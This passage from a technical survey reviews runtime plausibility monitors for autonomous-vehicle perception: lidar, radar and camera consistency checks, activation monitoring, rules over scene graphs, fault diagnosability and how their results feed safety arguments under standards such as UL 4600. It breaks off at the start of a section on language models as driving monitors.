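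Engineers can also have software learn what normal motion looks like instead of setting limits by hand. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes software that learns the usual range of an object's features and scores unlikely tracks, including ghosts. The software is mainly for finding mistakes in stored data.

### Missed objects on recorded drives

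The 2021 monitor was designed on the assumption that software could easily remove the lidar points that come from the road. This is difficult in practice because roads slope and sensors are noisy, and removing too many points could erase a real obstacle. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) addressed the problem with a hierarchy of filters.

The first filter follows neighbouring lidar points outwards from the car. While the slope between them stays below 5 degrees, it classifies them as road. A steeper rise suggests an obstacle, unless the points are high enough for the car to pass underneath. The monitor keeps every point that this filter rates as very likely to belong to an obstacle. For doubtful points, it uses two neural networks, one for lidar data and one for the camera image. The networks can add points but cannot remove any that the filter rated as very likely,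 so an obvious obstacle is kept even if a network misses it.

The researchers tested the monitor on recorded drives from the company Lyft, together with PointPillars, a lidar-based object detector. They counted only objects on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The test frames contained 3,046 such objects.

| Detector's confidence threshold | Missed without monitor | False detections without monitor | Missed with monitor | False detections with monitor |
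|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor recovered 86 of the 90 missed objects (96%) and added 53 false detections. The four objects it missed were each heavily hidden behind a detected vehicle. Lowering the detector's own threshold to 0.2 worked less well, leaving 20 objects undetected and producing 115 false detections. Even at a threshold of 0.3, the detector missed a clearly visible cyclist.

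The monitor added no more than about 1.3 false detections for each object it recovered at any threshold. This is far better than the 505 false alarms per caught error in the earlier worked example, but the error rates were very different. PointPillars missed 3% of the objects at a threshold of 0.5, about 300 times the error rate in that example. The Lyft test also counted each frame separately, so some missed objects may have been detected a moment later.

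Buerkle and colleagues give the monitor's false alarm rate as below 2%, measured as the share of reported objects that were false, not the share of empty places wrongly flagged. The false detections included overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind a car on a wet road. Some of the plants counted as obstacles on the road because the map was inaccurate.

The monitor alone missed 4 objects and made 59 false detections, almost the same as the combined system at a threshold of 0.5. The combined system is therefore about as reliable as the monitor, even though the detector still supplies the classes and precise boxes. The detector and monitor also use the same lidar, so a sensor fault could make both fail at once. The training and test frames came from the same drives, which probably made the neural networks perform better than they would on new roads.

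The test area suits city speeds. A car braking from 100 kilometres per hour at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop, so an alarm at 36 metres would come too late to avoid a stationary object by braking alone.

### When the camera and lidar disagree

A simpler design runs one detector on camera images and another on lidar data, then compares their results. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) gives an example from nuScenes in which the camera detector missed a car and the lidar detector overestimated the size of a truck. A rule requiring the two detectors to agree flagged the scene. Another rule caught the camera detector reporting three trucks where there was one.

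*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a trial on a test vehicle in which the camera network classified a poster as a truck. The lidar network did not recognise a vehicle there, and the monitor flagged the disagreement.

A disagreement between detectors does not show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) looks for the faulty component using a graph that links each consistency test to the components that could make it fail. If several tests involving the camera fail and the tests without it pass, the camera is probably at fault. The method was tested on driving software in a simulator.

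### Calculating the radar signature that should appear

The radar check in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* tests a neural network's prediction of a vehicle's position, size and heading. It is meant for the moments before a crash, when a vehicle may appear too suddenly for the software to build up a track. It therefore works from a single radar frame:

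1. It divides the predicted box into cells 10 centimetres wide and works out which sides of the vehicle face the radar.
2. For each cell near the edge of the box, it calculates how strong the reflection should be and how many radar detections to expect. Wheel areas should produce extra detections, because different parts of a rolling wheel move at anything from zero to twice the vehicle's speed.
3. It compares the expected pattern with the observed one.
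4. It repeats the calculation with the box turned by every whole number of degrees from −10 to +10, then selects the heading that fits best.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Suppose radar detections fall into four strips along the side of a car, each 10 centimetres wide (the numbers are invented):

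| | Strip 1 | Strip 2 | Strip 3 | Strip 4 | Distance from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Observation A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 2 cm |
| Observation B | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 6 cm |

In observation A, 20% of the detections are one strip away from where they should be, so the distance is 0.2 × 10 = 2 centimetres. In observation B, 20% are three strips away, so the distance is 0.2 × 30 = 6 centimetres. Subtracting the percentages strip by strip would give the same total difference for both, although B fits the predicted car much less well.

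The method calculates such distances for the position, number and strength of the detections. It rescales each measure to a range of 0 to 1 across the 21 headings and adds the three.

The researchers tested the method on 1,192 frames of one vehicle driving past a stationary radar in an indoor hall. The average heading error fell from 3.50 to 2.84 degrees, and the share of frames with an error of at least 5 degrees fell from 23.7% to 15.9%.

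The method also altered correct headings. When given the true heading in 7,324 other frames, it turned the box by 3.35 degrees on average, almost as much as the network's average error in the main test. The correction helps overall, but it introduces small errors while removing some large ones.

This method makes corrections but does not yet raise alarms, so it has no detection rate or false alarm rate. Adding a threshold would not be enough to turn it into an alarm, because the rescaling shows which heading fits best but not whether any heading fits well. The distances also compare proportions, so a ghost with a few scattered detections could resemble a car that should produce many.

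More than 5% of the network's headings were wrong by over 11 degrees, so a 10-degree turn could not fully correct them. The researchers do not report the computing time, and they tuned the physical model to this radar.

### Looking for recognisable parts

An image check can also look for the parts an object should have. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) cut out each detected object and apply a filter that keeps edges but removes most effects of colour and lighting. A small network then scores ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg, hand, wheel, window, headlight, door and license plate. A second network uses only those scores to choose between a person and a car. If its answer differs from the detector's label, the check raises an alarm.

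Engineers can inspect the scores to see why the check raised an alarm. For example, the detector may have reported a car where the check found no wheels, windows or license plate.

The filter made the check much more robust to bad weather. In images with artificial fog, the check classified 85% of people correctly with the filter and 35% without it. In clear images, the filter lowered accuracy slightly, from 89% to 87%.

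The check was much better at finding a detector's errors after the researchers trained it on examples of those errors. They tested it on COCO photographs and on KITTI, a collection of recorded drives.

| Test | Class | Errors caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ghost objects | Person | 4% | 20% |
| COCO, ghost objects | Car | 12% | 26% |
| KITTI, before extra training | Pedestrian | 1% | 83% |
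| KITTI, before extra training | Car | 7% | 96% |
| KITTI, after extra training | Pedestrian | 95% | 72% |
| KITTI, after extra training | Car | 56% | 81% |

The COCO results may understate how well the check works. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 supposed ghosts that the check had accepted, and most were due to missing or inconsistent labels.

The improvement on KITTI came from training the check on the mistakes one detector made in about 3,700 images. A new detector might make different mistakes, so the check may need further training whenever engineers replace the detector.

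After the extra training, 28% of the alarms about pedestrians flagged correct detections, so deleting every flagged detection would remove many real pedestrians. Deletion would also be dangerous for some of the correct alarms, because the KITTI test also counted a badly placed box around a real person as an error. Deleting that detection would remove the person instead of correcting the box.

The check examines only what is inside the box, so it cannot find missed objects or use the rest of the scene. Keser and colleagues expect its small networks to run quickly but did not measure their runtime.

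### Fitting a car to the lidar points

Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, test whether a car could physically occupy a reported 3D box. They give each box a penalty, called an energy, which is zero for a perfect fit. It has four parts:

- how far the lidar points lie from the surface of a typical car shape
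- how poorly the outline of that shape matches the car's outline in the camera image
- how far the box is above or below the ground
- how far the box tilts relative to the ground

The height penalty is the square of the distance from the ground in metres. With the researchers' limit of 0.5, the check rejects a level box that floats more than about 0.7 metres above the road (0.7² ≈ 0.5).

For boxes that pass the simple tests, the software moves and reshapes the typical car shape until it fits the lidar points as well as possible. It then repeats the fit with much more weight on keeping the wheels on the ground. A truck labelled as a car might pass the first fit if the software shifts the shape into an unnatural position, but the second fit should be worse because the extra weight pulls the wheels back to the road.

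Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the limit using nuScenes boxes that they deliberately displaced. They then applied the check to a camera-based detector on KITTI and found far fewer false detections. Their graphs show a large improvement in precision, but they did not report the check's detection rate or false alarm rate.

The check took 680 milliseconds per sample on an ordinary processor, most of it spent reshaping the car. It covers objects up to 30 metres ahead. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels that distance in about 1.1 seconds, so the calculation would take more than half of that time. The researchers expect a graphics processor to make the check much faster.

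The check also rejected some real cars because their movement or sensor noise had distorted the lidar points. It treats a detected car as false if a separate camera network finds no outline for it, so a mistake by that network could delete a car that the main detector had found.

### Watching the detector instead of the scene

A monitor can look for signs of trouble inside the detector instead of using knowledge of the scene. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, by recording its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It summarises each group of activations with five statistics, such as the average and the maximum. A small network uses these summaries from four frames to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user.

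The test used 6,019 nuScenes frames, and CenterPoint had missed at least one road user in 918 of them. TRIM had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that saw only one frame. Its false alarm rate depended heavily on how many of the errors it had to catch:

| Frames with a miss that TRIM flagged | Correct frames that TRIM flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
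| 95% | 75.9% |

At the strictest of these settings, TRIM would flag 79% of all frames, and about four in five alarms would be false. An alarm also gives no location, so the car could respond only by driving more cautiously in general. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as a low-compute source of supporting evidence rather than a complete safety system. Its final network runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, excluding the time needed to collect and summarise the activations.

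The monitor tested on the Lyft recordings did much better than TRIM, catching 96% of missed objects with few false detections. That doesn't prove scene knowledge beats activation monitoring, because the tests differed in almost every respect. TRIM was tested on whole frames and on an area extending 50 metres ahead. Its test counted a box more than 3 metres from the real object as a miss, while the Lyft test accepted any box that overlapped the object.

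| Check | Data | Errors | Detection rate | False alarms | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar grid | nuScenes | Objects shifted on purpose | About 90% for large shifts | None in simulation with position noise up to 0.3 m | 12–18 ms |
| Motion history | Simulation | Sudden speed errors above 2 m/s | About 90% or more | Below 0.5% | 5–13 ms |
| Filtered lidar grid | Lyft | Missed objects | 96% at threshold 0.5 | 53 more false detections | Not reported |
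| Radar signature | One car in a hall | Wrong heading | No alarm | No alarm | Not reported |
| Recognisable parts | KITTI, after extra training | Ghosts and badly placed boxes | 95% pedestrians, 56% cars | 28% and 19% of alarms | Not reported |
| Car shape and ground | KITTI | False detections of cars | Not reported | Not reported | 680 ms |
| Activations (TRIM) | nuScenes | Frames with a missed road user | 95% | 75.9% of correct frames | 0.16 ms for the final network |

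None of these studies compares a scene-based check with an activation monitor on the same detector and recordings. Yatbaz and colleagues compared TRIM with random guessing, the detector's confidence and simpler ways of using its activations. A direct comparison looks feasible because nuScenes already contains the lidar points an occupancy grid needs. Until someone runs one, the best argument for the grid is that it can locate an object from measurements the detector may have misread, whereas TRIM relies on the activations of the detector that made the mistake.

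### What a recording cannot show

In a recording, the car follows the same path whether or not a monitor raises an alarm, so replay can show that the monitor detected a cyclist, but not that the car would have stopped in time. The harm from false alarms is just as uncertain. Buerkle and colleagues argue that a false obstacle in the spray behind another car would only make the following car keep slightly more distance. That may be true if the following car slows gently, but sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

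Braking also changes what the sensors measure next. The front of the car dips, which tilts the lidar and could make the road harder to separate from obstacles. A false alarm that triggers braking might then cause another one, or slowing down might give the detector time to correct itself, but a recording doesn't show either effect.

Error counts from separate frames are also a poor guide to the number of dangerous events. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres in that time. A pedestrian missed in one labelled frame might be detected again moments later or might stay undetected until a collision.

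### Checks between connected vehicles

Lidar cannot detect a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van, but a car on the other side might. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024), in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose that vehicles and roadside sensors share lists of the objects they detect. A monitor would combine these lists into a common model of the scene and compare each vehicle's list with it. If several vehicles or sensors detect a pedestrian whom one car has missed, the monitor could warn that car or switch it to a fallback system. Keser also planned to use shared perception to check neural networks automatically.

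*Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) describes a similar approach with an occupancy grid. The method first checks whether each vehicle's own data is consistent, then looks for contradictions between vehicles. It estimates reliability separately for each cell, so a disagreement at one corner of a junction need not make the rest less reliable. Cells that no vehicle can see remain unreliable.

Castelino and colleagues outline a simulation for testing their proposal and identify several obstacles. A roadside monitor would be independent of the car's computer, but messages might arrive too late. A monitor inside the car would respond faster but might have to process many messages. The approach also relies on participants having different perception systems. Cars of the same model would see the pedestrian from different angles but run the same detector, so they could all make the same mistake.

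## Rules over scene graphs, and what a safety argument can claim for them

Engineers can also write rules about what a scene may contain and test the perception software's output against them. A program then needs a description of the scene that it can search. One such description is a scene graph, which represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. The graph of a small junction might contain these links:

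- car – in – lane 1
- light A – attached to – pole P
- light A – controls – lane 1
- person B – on – crossing

### Two rules at a junction

A spatial rule tests one graph at a time. Suppose the first rule is that every traffic light is attached to a pole or gantry:

for every traffic light x, there is an object y such that x is attached to y, and y is a pole or a gantry

A temporal rule compares graphs from different moments. Suppose the second rule is that a pedestrian does not become a car and back within a second:

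no track has the classes pedestrian, car, pedestrian at times t₁ < t₂ < t₃ with t₃ − t₁ ≤ 1 second

The table applies both rules to three invented scenes.

| Scene | Reported light | Reported classes of person B | Spatial rule | Temporal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | On a pole | Pedestrian throughout | Holds | Holds |
| Detector errors | On a lorry (really its rear lamp) | Pedestrian, car, pedestrian in 0.3 seconds | Violated | Violated |
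| Lorry carrying traffic lights | On a lorry (a real traffic light) | Pedestrian throughout | Violated | Holds |

The graphs for the second and third scenes contain the same link from a traffic light to a lorry. The spatial rule flags both, and nothing in the graphs shows that one is a lamp misread as a traffic light and the other is a real traffic light carried as cargo.

For planning, it mainly matters whether the light controls the automated vehicle's lane. A more useful rule might be that a light on a moving vehicle controls no lane. This gives the right answer in both scenes without deleting any object. But the rule no longer applies when the loaded lorry stops at the junction. Extending it to stationary vehicles would cause a new error at roadworks, where a working signal may stand on a trailer. The original rule has simpler exceptions too, since it would flag every American traffic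 light that hangs from a cable.

The temporal rule is safer because no real pedestrian turns into a car. If the rule fires, the software has made an error, although the detector may not be the cause. The tracker might have attached a passing car's box to the pedestrian's track.

### Drawing a rule as a graph

*Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) proposes drawing each rule as a graph, so that people can discuss it without learning a query language. An object model lists the classes of object, their attributes and the possible relations between them. An abstract scene graph then shows the objects and relations that a rule requires, along with conditions on their attributes. One example is the rule that a car starts braking once it is within 20 metres of a stationary obstacle. The graph for this rule includes the car and the obstacle, sets the obstacle's speed to zero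 and limits the distance between them.

During driving, other software turns the sensor data into a concrete scene graph of the current situation. The monitor searches this graph for a part that includes the car itself and has the same types of object and relation as the abstract graph. If the monitor finds one, it checks the conditions against the measured values. The scene satisfies the rule if a matching part meets all the conditions.

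The search is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In a scene with 50 objects, a pattern of four objects has 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 ≈ 5.5 million possible assignments. Object types rule out most of these, but Saxena and colleagues still conclude that the search limits the method's use at runtime and that they need an alternative. Tests on automotive hardware are still to come. The traffic-light rule avoids the search problem because a program can check the lights one by one, following a single link from each.

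The definition requires only one matching part, so it cannot directly express a rule about every traffic light. It could also let the monitor accept a manoeuvre that breaks a rule. Suppose a car must stay at least 30 metres from oncoming traffic as it pulls out around an obstacle, and two cars are approaching, one 60 metres away and the other 10. The monitor could match only the farther car and find no violation. The current program assumes there is never more than one match.

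It also reports a violation if it finds no match. On an empty road, the braking rule would fail because there is no obstacle to match. A working monitor would need a separate test of whether each rule applies.

### Rules about how the car drives

Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*. They wrote their rules as text queries and checked three leading driving systems against them in CARLA. On average, the systems broke 71% of the rules in at least one test.

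These rules concern the car's driving rather than the plausibility of its perception, but they use the same kind of graph. The published code, less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, shows how the monitor decides whether a red light applies to the car. The monitor collects all red lights, follows their "controls" links to a set of lanes, and checks whether the car's own lane is in that set. A red light on a lorry would therefore have no effect unless the graph wrongly linked it to the car's lane.

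Temporal rules need memory, so the monitor turns each one into a finite automaton, which moves between a few fixed states as new graphs arrive. Toledo (2025) gives an example in *SD4AS* in which one system, TCP, runs a stop line. At 21 seconds, the line appears in the graph and the automaton enters a state that means the car still has to stop. At 22 seconds, the car is still moving. At 23 seconds, the line no longer applies to the car's lane and the car has not stopped, so the automaton enters its violation state.

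The researchers tested nine rules, three of them with three different settings, on ten routes per system. The monitor recorded at most one violation of each rule version per route.

| Driving system | Rule versions broken at least once, of 15 | Violations, of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 11 | 72 |
| TCP | 9 | 51 |
| LAV | 12 | 65 |

Some of these violations resulted more from how the rules were written than from how the systems drove. One rule forbids stopping without a reason and counts another vehicle as a reason only if it is within 7 metres. The systems broke this rule 17 times. Toledo found that nine of the stops were unjustified. In four others, the car had stopped for a stationary vehicle slightly further away, and in the last four a traffic light was just changing from red. Another rule limits the time a car may take to clear a junction. Raising the limit from 5 to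 10 seconds reduced TCP's violations from eight to none.

The monitor took 355 milliseconds on average to build a graph and evaluate the rules, so the researchers ran it twice a second. That is fast enough for a lane change or a stop line but too slow for the pedestrian rule, because a wrong label that lasts 0.3 seconds could fall entirely between two graphs.

### Rules about detections over time

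Rules that use only the detector's boxes and labels can run much faster. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, describe a tool that evaluates temporal rules about a varying number of objects. They give two examples:

- If the detector reports an object with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, then the same object was in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.
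- The boxes of an object in two consecutive frames overlap by at least 30%.

The first rule targets flickering. Its exception for the image edges prevents false alarms when objects enter or leave the camera's view. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van first appears in the middle of the image. If the detector recognises the pedestrian at once with high confidence, the rule fires on a correct detection when that detection is urgently needed. One of the simulated scenes has a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road, but Balakrishnan and colleagues did not measure how often the rules fired correctly.

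They measured only computing time. With two objects in view, each rule took about 7 microseconds per frame. With ten objects, the two rules took 540 and 630 microseconds, still less than a millisecond. The growth is steep because computing time rises exponentially with the number of objects a rule refers to at once.

The overlap rule depends on the frame rate. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways between frames, 80% of it still overlaps its previous position. At a quarter of the frame rate, it moves 80 pixels and the overlap falls to 20%, so the rule flags correct output.

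*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* has better evidence on how often such alarms are right. Its rules are short pieces of ordinary code. To check that an object labelled a pedestrian keeps that label, an engineer would specify how to identify the same object across frames and which attribute should stay constant. The software raises an alarm if the attribute differs between any two frames, however far apart they are. It can also propose a correction, by default the object's most common label. A separate time limit catches objects that appear or disappear too briefly.

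The researchers inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each rule. The first three rules in the table ran on street video recorded at night, and the fourth on nuScenes.

| Rule | Alarms caused by an error in a model's output |
|---|---|
| An object disappears briefly | 96% |
| An object appears only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Camera and lidar detections disagree | 98% |

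All remaining alarms from the first two rules came from mistakes in matching objects between frames, like attaching a car's box to a pedestrian's track. The rules also caught errors the detector had made with high confidence.

The study did not measure what share of all errors the rules caught. Its high percentages also depend on how many mistakes the detectors made. With a better detector and the same number of false alarms, a smaller share of the alarms would be correct, for the base-rate reasons given earlier.

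### Finding the module at fault

When the camera and lidar disagree, an engineer also wants to know which one is wrong. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2021), Antonante, Spivak and Carlone adapt a 1960s theory about groups of computers that test each other. They represent each perception module as a node and each consistency test as an arrow from the module doing the test to the one being tested. They then use the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of which modules are faulty.

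The theory assumes that a working module always gives correct test results, while a faulty one may give any result. A system of n modules can then identify every faulty module, as long as there are no more than κ of them, if and only if three conditions hold:

1. κ is at most (n − 1)/2.
2. At least κ other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, any group of n − 2κ + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

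The first condition means that working modules must outnumber faulty ones. With two modules, κ is zero, so a disagreement proves that there is a fault but not which module has it. With three modules that all test each other, κ can be one. If the lidar and radar agree and both disagree with the camera, the camera is at fault. But if the lidar and radar have both missed the same overturned lorry, there are two faults, and the same reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion that the camera is at fault.

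Tests over time can help identify faults. Antonante and colleagues monitored an object-detection system with four modules: camera, lidar, radar and a module that combines their results. Tests at a single moment can identify one fault in this system. Adding tests that link two consecutive moments gives a graph of eight nodes, one for each module at each moment, and raises the number of identifiable faults to two. The gain is smaller than it looks because a camera that fails at both moments counts as two faults.

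The researchers tested the method on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, with an overturned truck in the car's lane. They modelled the scene on a Tesla crash in Taiwan in 2020. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of 20 runs and hit it in all 14. Another 20 runs had no truck.

| Conditions | Critical alarms before an imminent collision | Critical alarms with no imminent collision |
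|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 0% |
| Night | 99.42% | 0.58% |
| Rain | 91.53% | 8.47% |
| Traffic | 94.96% | 5.04% |

Antonante and colleagues conclude that their monitor would have prevented nearly all the accidents. The alarms came about four seconds before impact on average, which supports that conclusion at city speeds. However, the two percentages in every row add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the critical alarms rather than a detection rate and a false alarm rate. In the rain, some false alarms occurred because Apollo had reported patches of wet road as obstacles.

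A second experiment went beyond the theoretical limit of one identifiable fault. The researchers fed false GPS readings to the software that calculates the car's position, which corrupted the position estimate as well and so produced two faults. The monitor detected the problem every time. It never correctly identified the faulty modules using tests from a single moment, but did so in 46% of cases using tests over two moments.

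The method can also include rules about context. Antonante and colleagues suggest testing whether a pedestrian's box lies in a sensible part of the map, such as a pavement, and not in the middle of a motorway. If a real pedestrian were on a motorway, that test would fail even though every module was working. The guarantee assumes that working modules give correct test results, so it would not apply in this case.

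### Rules that are hard to write in symbols

Some conditions are easy to recognise but hard to define. Defining "the lorry is carrying traffic lights as cargo", for example, would require classes and relations that most perception systems do not have. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces such definitions with example images.

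A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar scenes. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of a condition. The monitor treats the condition as true if the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold. Temporal logic combines such conditions into rules, such as "reach A and later B, and never C".

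In one example, the rule is that a robot arm must not be holding an object, and a frame violates it if its distance from reference images of an empty gripper exceeds 0.409. The distances in four consecutive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the rule is satisfied in the first three and violated in the fourth, when the gripper closes on the object.

The threshold determines which errors the monitor makes. Kapoor and colleagues offer one threshold that balances the two kinds of error and another that limits missed conditions. To set the second, they find the largest distance in each recorded run at which the condition was really true, then sort these distances. To miss the condition in at most 10% of new runs, an engineer with 19 recorded runs would set the threshold at the 18th smallest distance, since 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded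 ones, and they may not when a car enters an unfamiliar city.

In a simple simulated navigation task, the second threshold raised the share of true conditions the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its positive answers that were correct from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the method had an average F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B. The method got the order of steps right in four of five recordings, but not in the fifth, where the steps looked too much alike.

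Nobody has yet shown that this works for road scenes. A traffic light on a lorry may fill only a small part of the image, so the whole image could still look like an ordinary junction. The embeddings also come from another trained network, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret the resulting conditions. An engineer can see why the pole rule fired but cannot get a similar explanation from a distance of 0.427.

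### When the graph repeats the detector's mistake

A more basic weakness of all rules over scene graphs is that the graph usually comes from the perception software the rules are meant to check. If the detector misses the traffic light at the junction, the graph contains no light, so the rule that every traffic light is attached to a pole holds trivially, as does every rule of this form when the graph is empty.

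Toledo's results in CARLA are not affected by errors in the scene graphs, because the graphs came from the simulator's record of where everything was. He warns that in a real car, such errors would lead directly to wrong verdicts.

He then tested graphs made from camera images. He trained a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, to describe where vehicles, people and bicycles were in relation to the car, and ran three braking rules on 199 recordings from Waymo. Under one rule, the car must brake if it is travelling at 25 miles per hour or more and something is within 25 metres.

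| Distance to the object | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 m | 14 of 19 | 2 |
| 25 to 40 m | 7 of 9 | 2 |
| 40 to 60 m | 6 of 6 | 0 |

The model's task was made easier by giving it the true box around every object, so it could not overlook one. The rules also ignored whether an object was in the car's path, so the model did not have to work out lanes. It still missed seven violations. In one of them, a car was close to the 40-metre limit and the model put it on the wrong side.

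The best version of the model described scenes much less accurately without the boxes: its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74. It took about five seconds per image in both cases, far too long for a moving car.

An independent source can fill some of the gaps. If a map records a traffic light at the junction, engineers can add a rule that the graph must contain a light there, so a missed light will violate the rule. The map also helps with the loaded lorry, because it records no signal at the lorry's position. It cannot help with temporary signals that are not yet on the map. For objects that no map contains, such as pedestrians, the second source has to be sensor data, such as the raw lidar points discussed earlier.

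*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a single rule. Two different sensor sources must consistently detect every object in a zone around the car. The software calculates the zone from the car's speed and steering angle, and compares each object's class, distance, width and height in the two sources' lists.

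The rule was tested on a one-eighth-scale model car. When only one of the two sensors could detect a wooden pedestrian inside the zone, the monitor reported a conflict. It correctly reported none when the pedestrian was outside the zone, and when both sensors detected a traffic light inside it. The car and the objects were stationary in all three tests, so the results show that the program works as designed but give no error rates.

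The two sources were also less independent than the rule suggests. Both object lists came from YOLO Nano image detectors, and the distances in both came from the same lidar camera. If both detectors miss a pedestrian, both lists are empty and the monitor reports agreement.

### From a rule to a safety claim

A manufacturer that wants to put such a car on the road has to argue that it is safe enough, and standards influence what that argument must contain. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a sign. ISO/PAS 8800 is specific to AI in road vehicles.

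Aslam and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume a system has complete requirements to test against, but a trained detector does not. Rules over scene graphs can supply a few. For example, engineers can test the rule "a pedestrian does not become a car and back within a second", although a detector could meet it and still miss every pedestrian.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, lets a manufacturer connect a monitor to the safety argument through a safety performance indicator. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain that this is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as it stands, and the manufacturer has to respond.

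Herd and Heinemann go further and calculate how much confidence in a claim should change. Their example is the claim that a detector reliably finds traffic cones at roadworks. They use subjective logic, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, these are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The three values always add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. The first row of the table uses the detector's results before deployment, when it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The other rows apply the formulas to invented results from ten frames of driving.

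| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,334 cones found, 106 missed | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 10 frames without a violation | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 10 frames, 2 with violations | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Simply adding two such frames to the earlier evidence would leave belief almost unchanged, at about 0.955. Herd and Heinemann consider this response too slow for a safety warning, so they add a penalty that moves some belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames. If the penalty moved exactly that proportion, one-sixth, belief would fall to about 0.80. Frames without violations then restore it gradually.

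In the simulated drives, belief fell when the detector missed cones that hid one another, then slowly recovered. Belief rose on a drive without violations. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it produced little evidence.

The indicator in these experiments knew exactly which cones the detector had missed, because the simulator supplied the true list. On a real road, a plausibility check would have to take its place, and then the absence of alarms is weaker evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. If d is the check's detection rate and f its false alarm rate, then

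odds of an error after no alarm = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

With f = 1%, the odds of an error fall to about one-twentieth of their previous value if d = 95%, but only to about half if d = 50%. If the check uses a graph from the same detector, a missed cone has no node and so breaks no rule. For missed cones, d is therefore close to zero and the odds hardly change. The method of Herd and Heinemann would still count every such frame as a success, which would raise belief in a failing detector.

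Two details of the calculation could also produce too much confidence. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so an hour on a road without roadworks would strengthen the claim that the detector finds cones. The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the others. A car that waits beside a row of cones for a minute, at ten frames a second, records 600 successes and reduces uncertainty to 0.003, even though it has seen only one row of cones.

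Engineers can avoid the first problem by counting only frames in which another source, such as a map of roadworks, shows that cones are present. They could avoid the second by counting each set of roadworks once. Both changes make evidence accumulate much more slowly, but the resulting numbers are more informative.

A monitor can support only narrow claims. Engineers may be able to prove that its code evaluates a rule correctly. They can also report how often the rule fired, over what distance and in what conditions. To claim that few alarms mean few errors, they need the monitor's detection rate for those errors, measured against data that did not come from the detector. The safety argument should treat that rate and what the car does after an alarm as separate claims, each with its own evidence.

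UL 4600 also distinguishes leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones, such as the number of accidents. Alarms from a plausibility check are leading indicators, and a manufacturer can test their value by comparing them with lagging indicators. If a software update halves the alarms about pedestrians but the rate of collisions and near misses with pedestrians stays the same, the update may only have made the output look more plausible.

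## Simulated driving with a monitor that can change what the car does

In a simulator, researchers can run the same drive with and without a monitor and count the collisions. If the monitor's alarms can brake or steer the car, this is a closed-loop test, and it can show whether an alarm prevents a crash or leaves the car stuck. Several of the monitors below ran in simulators without affecting the driving, so their results cover only detection.

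### Language models as driving monitors

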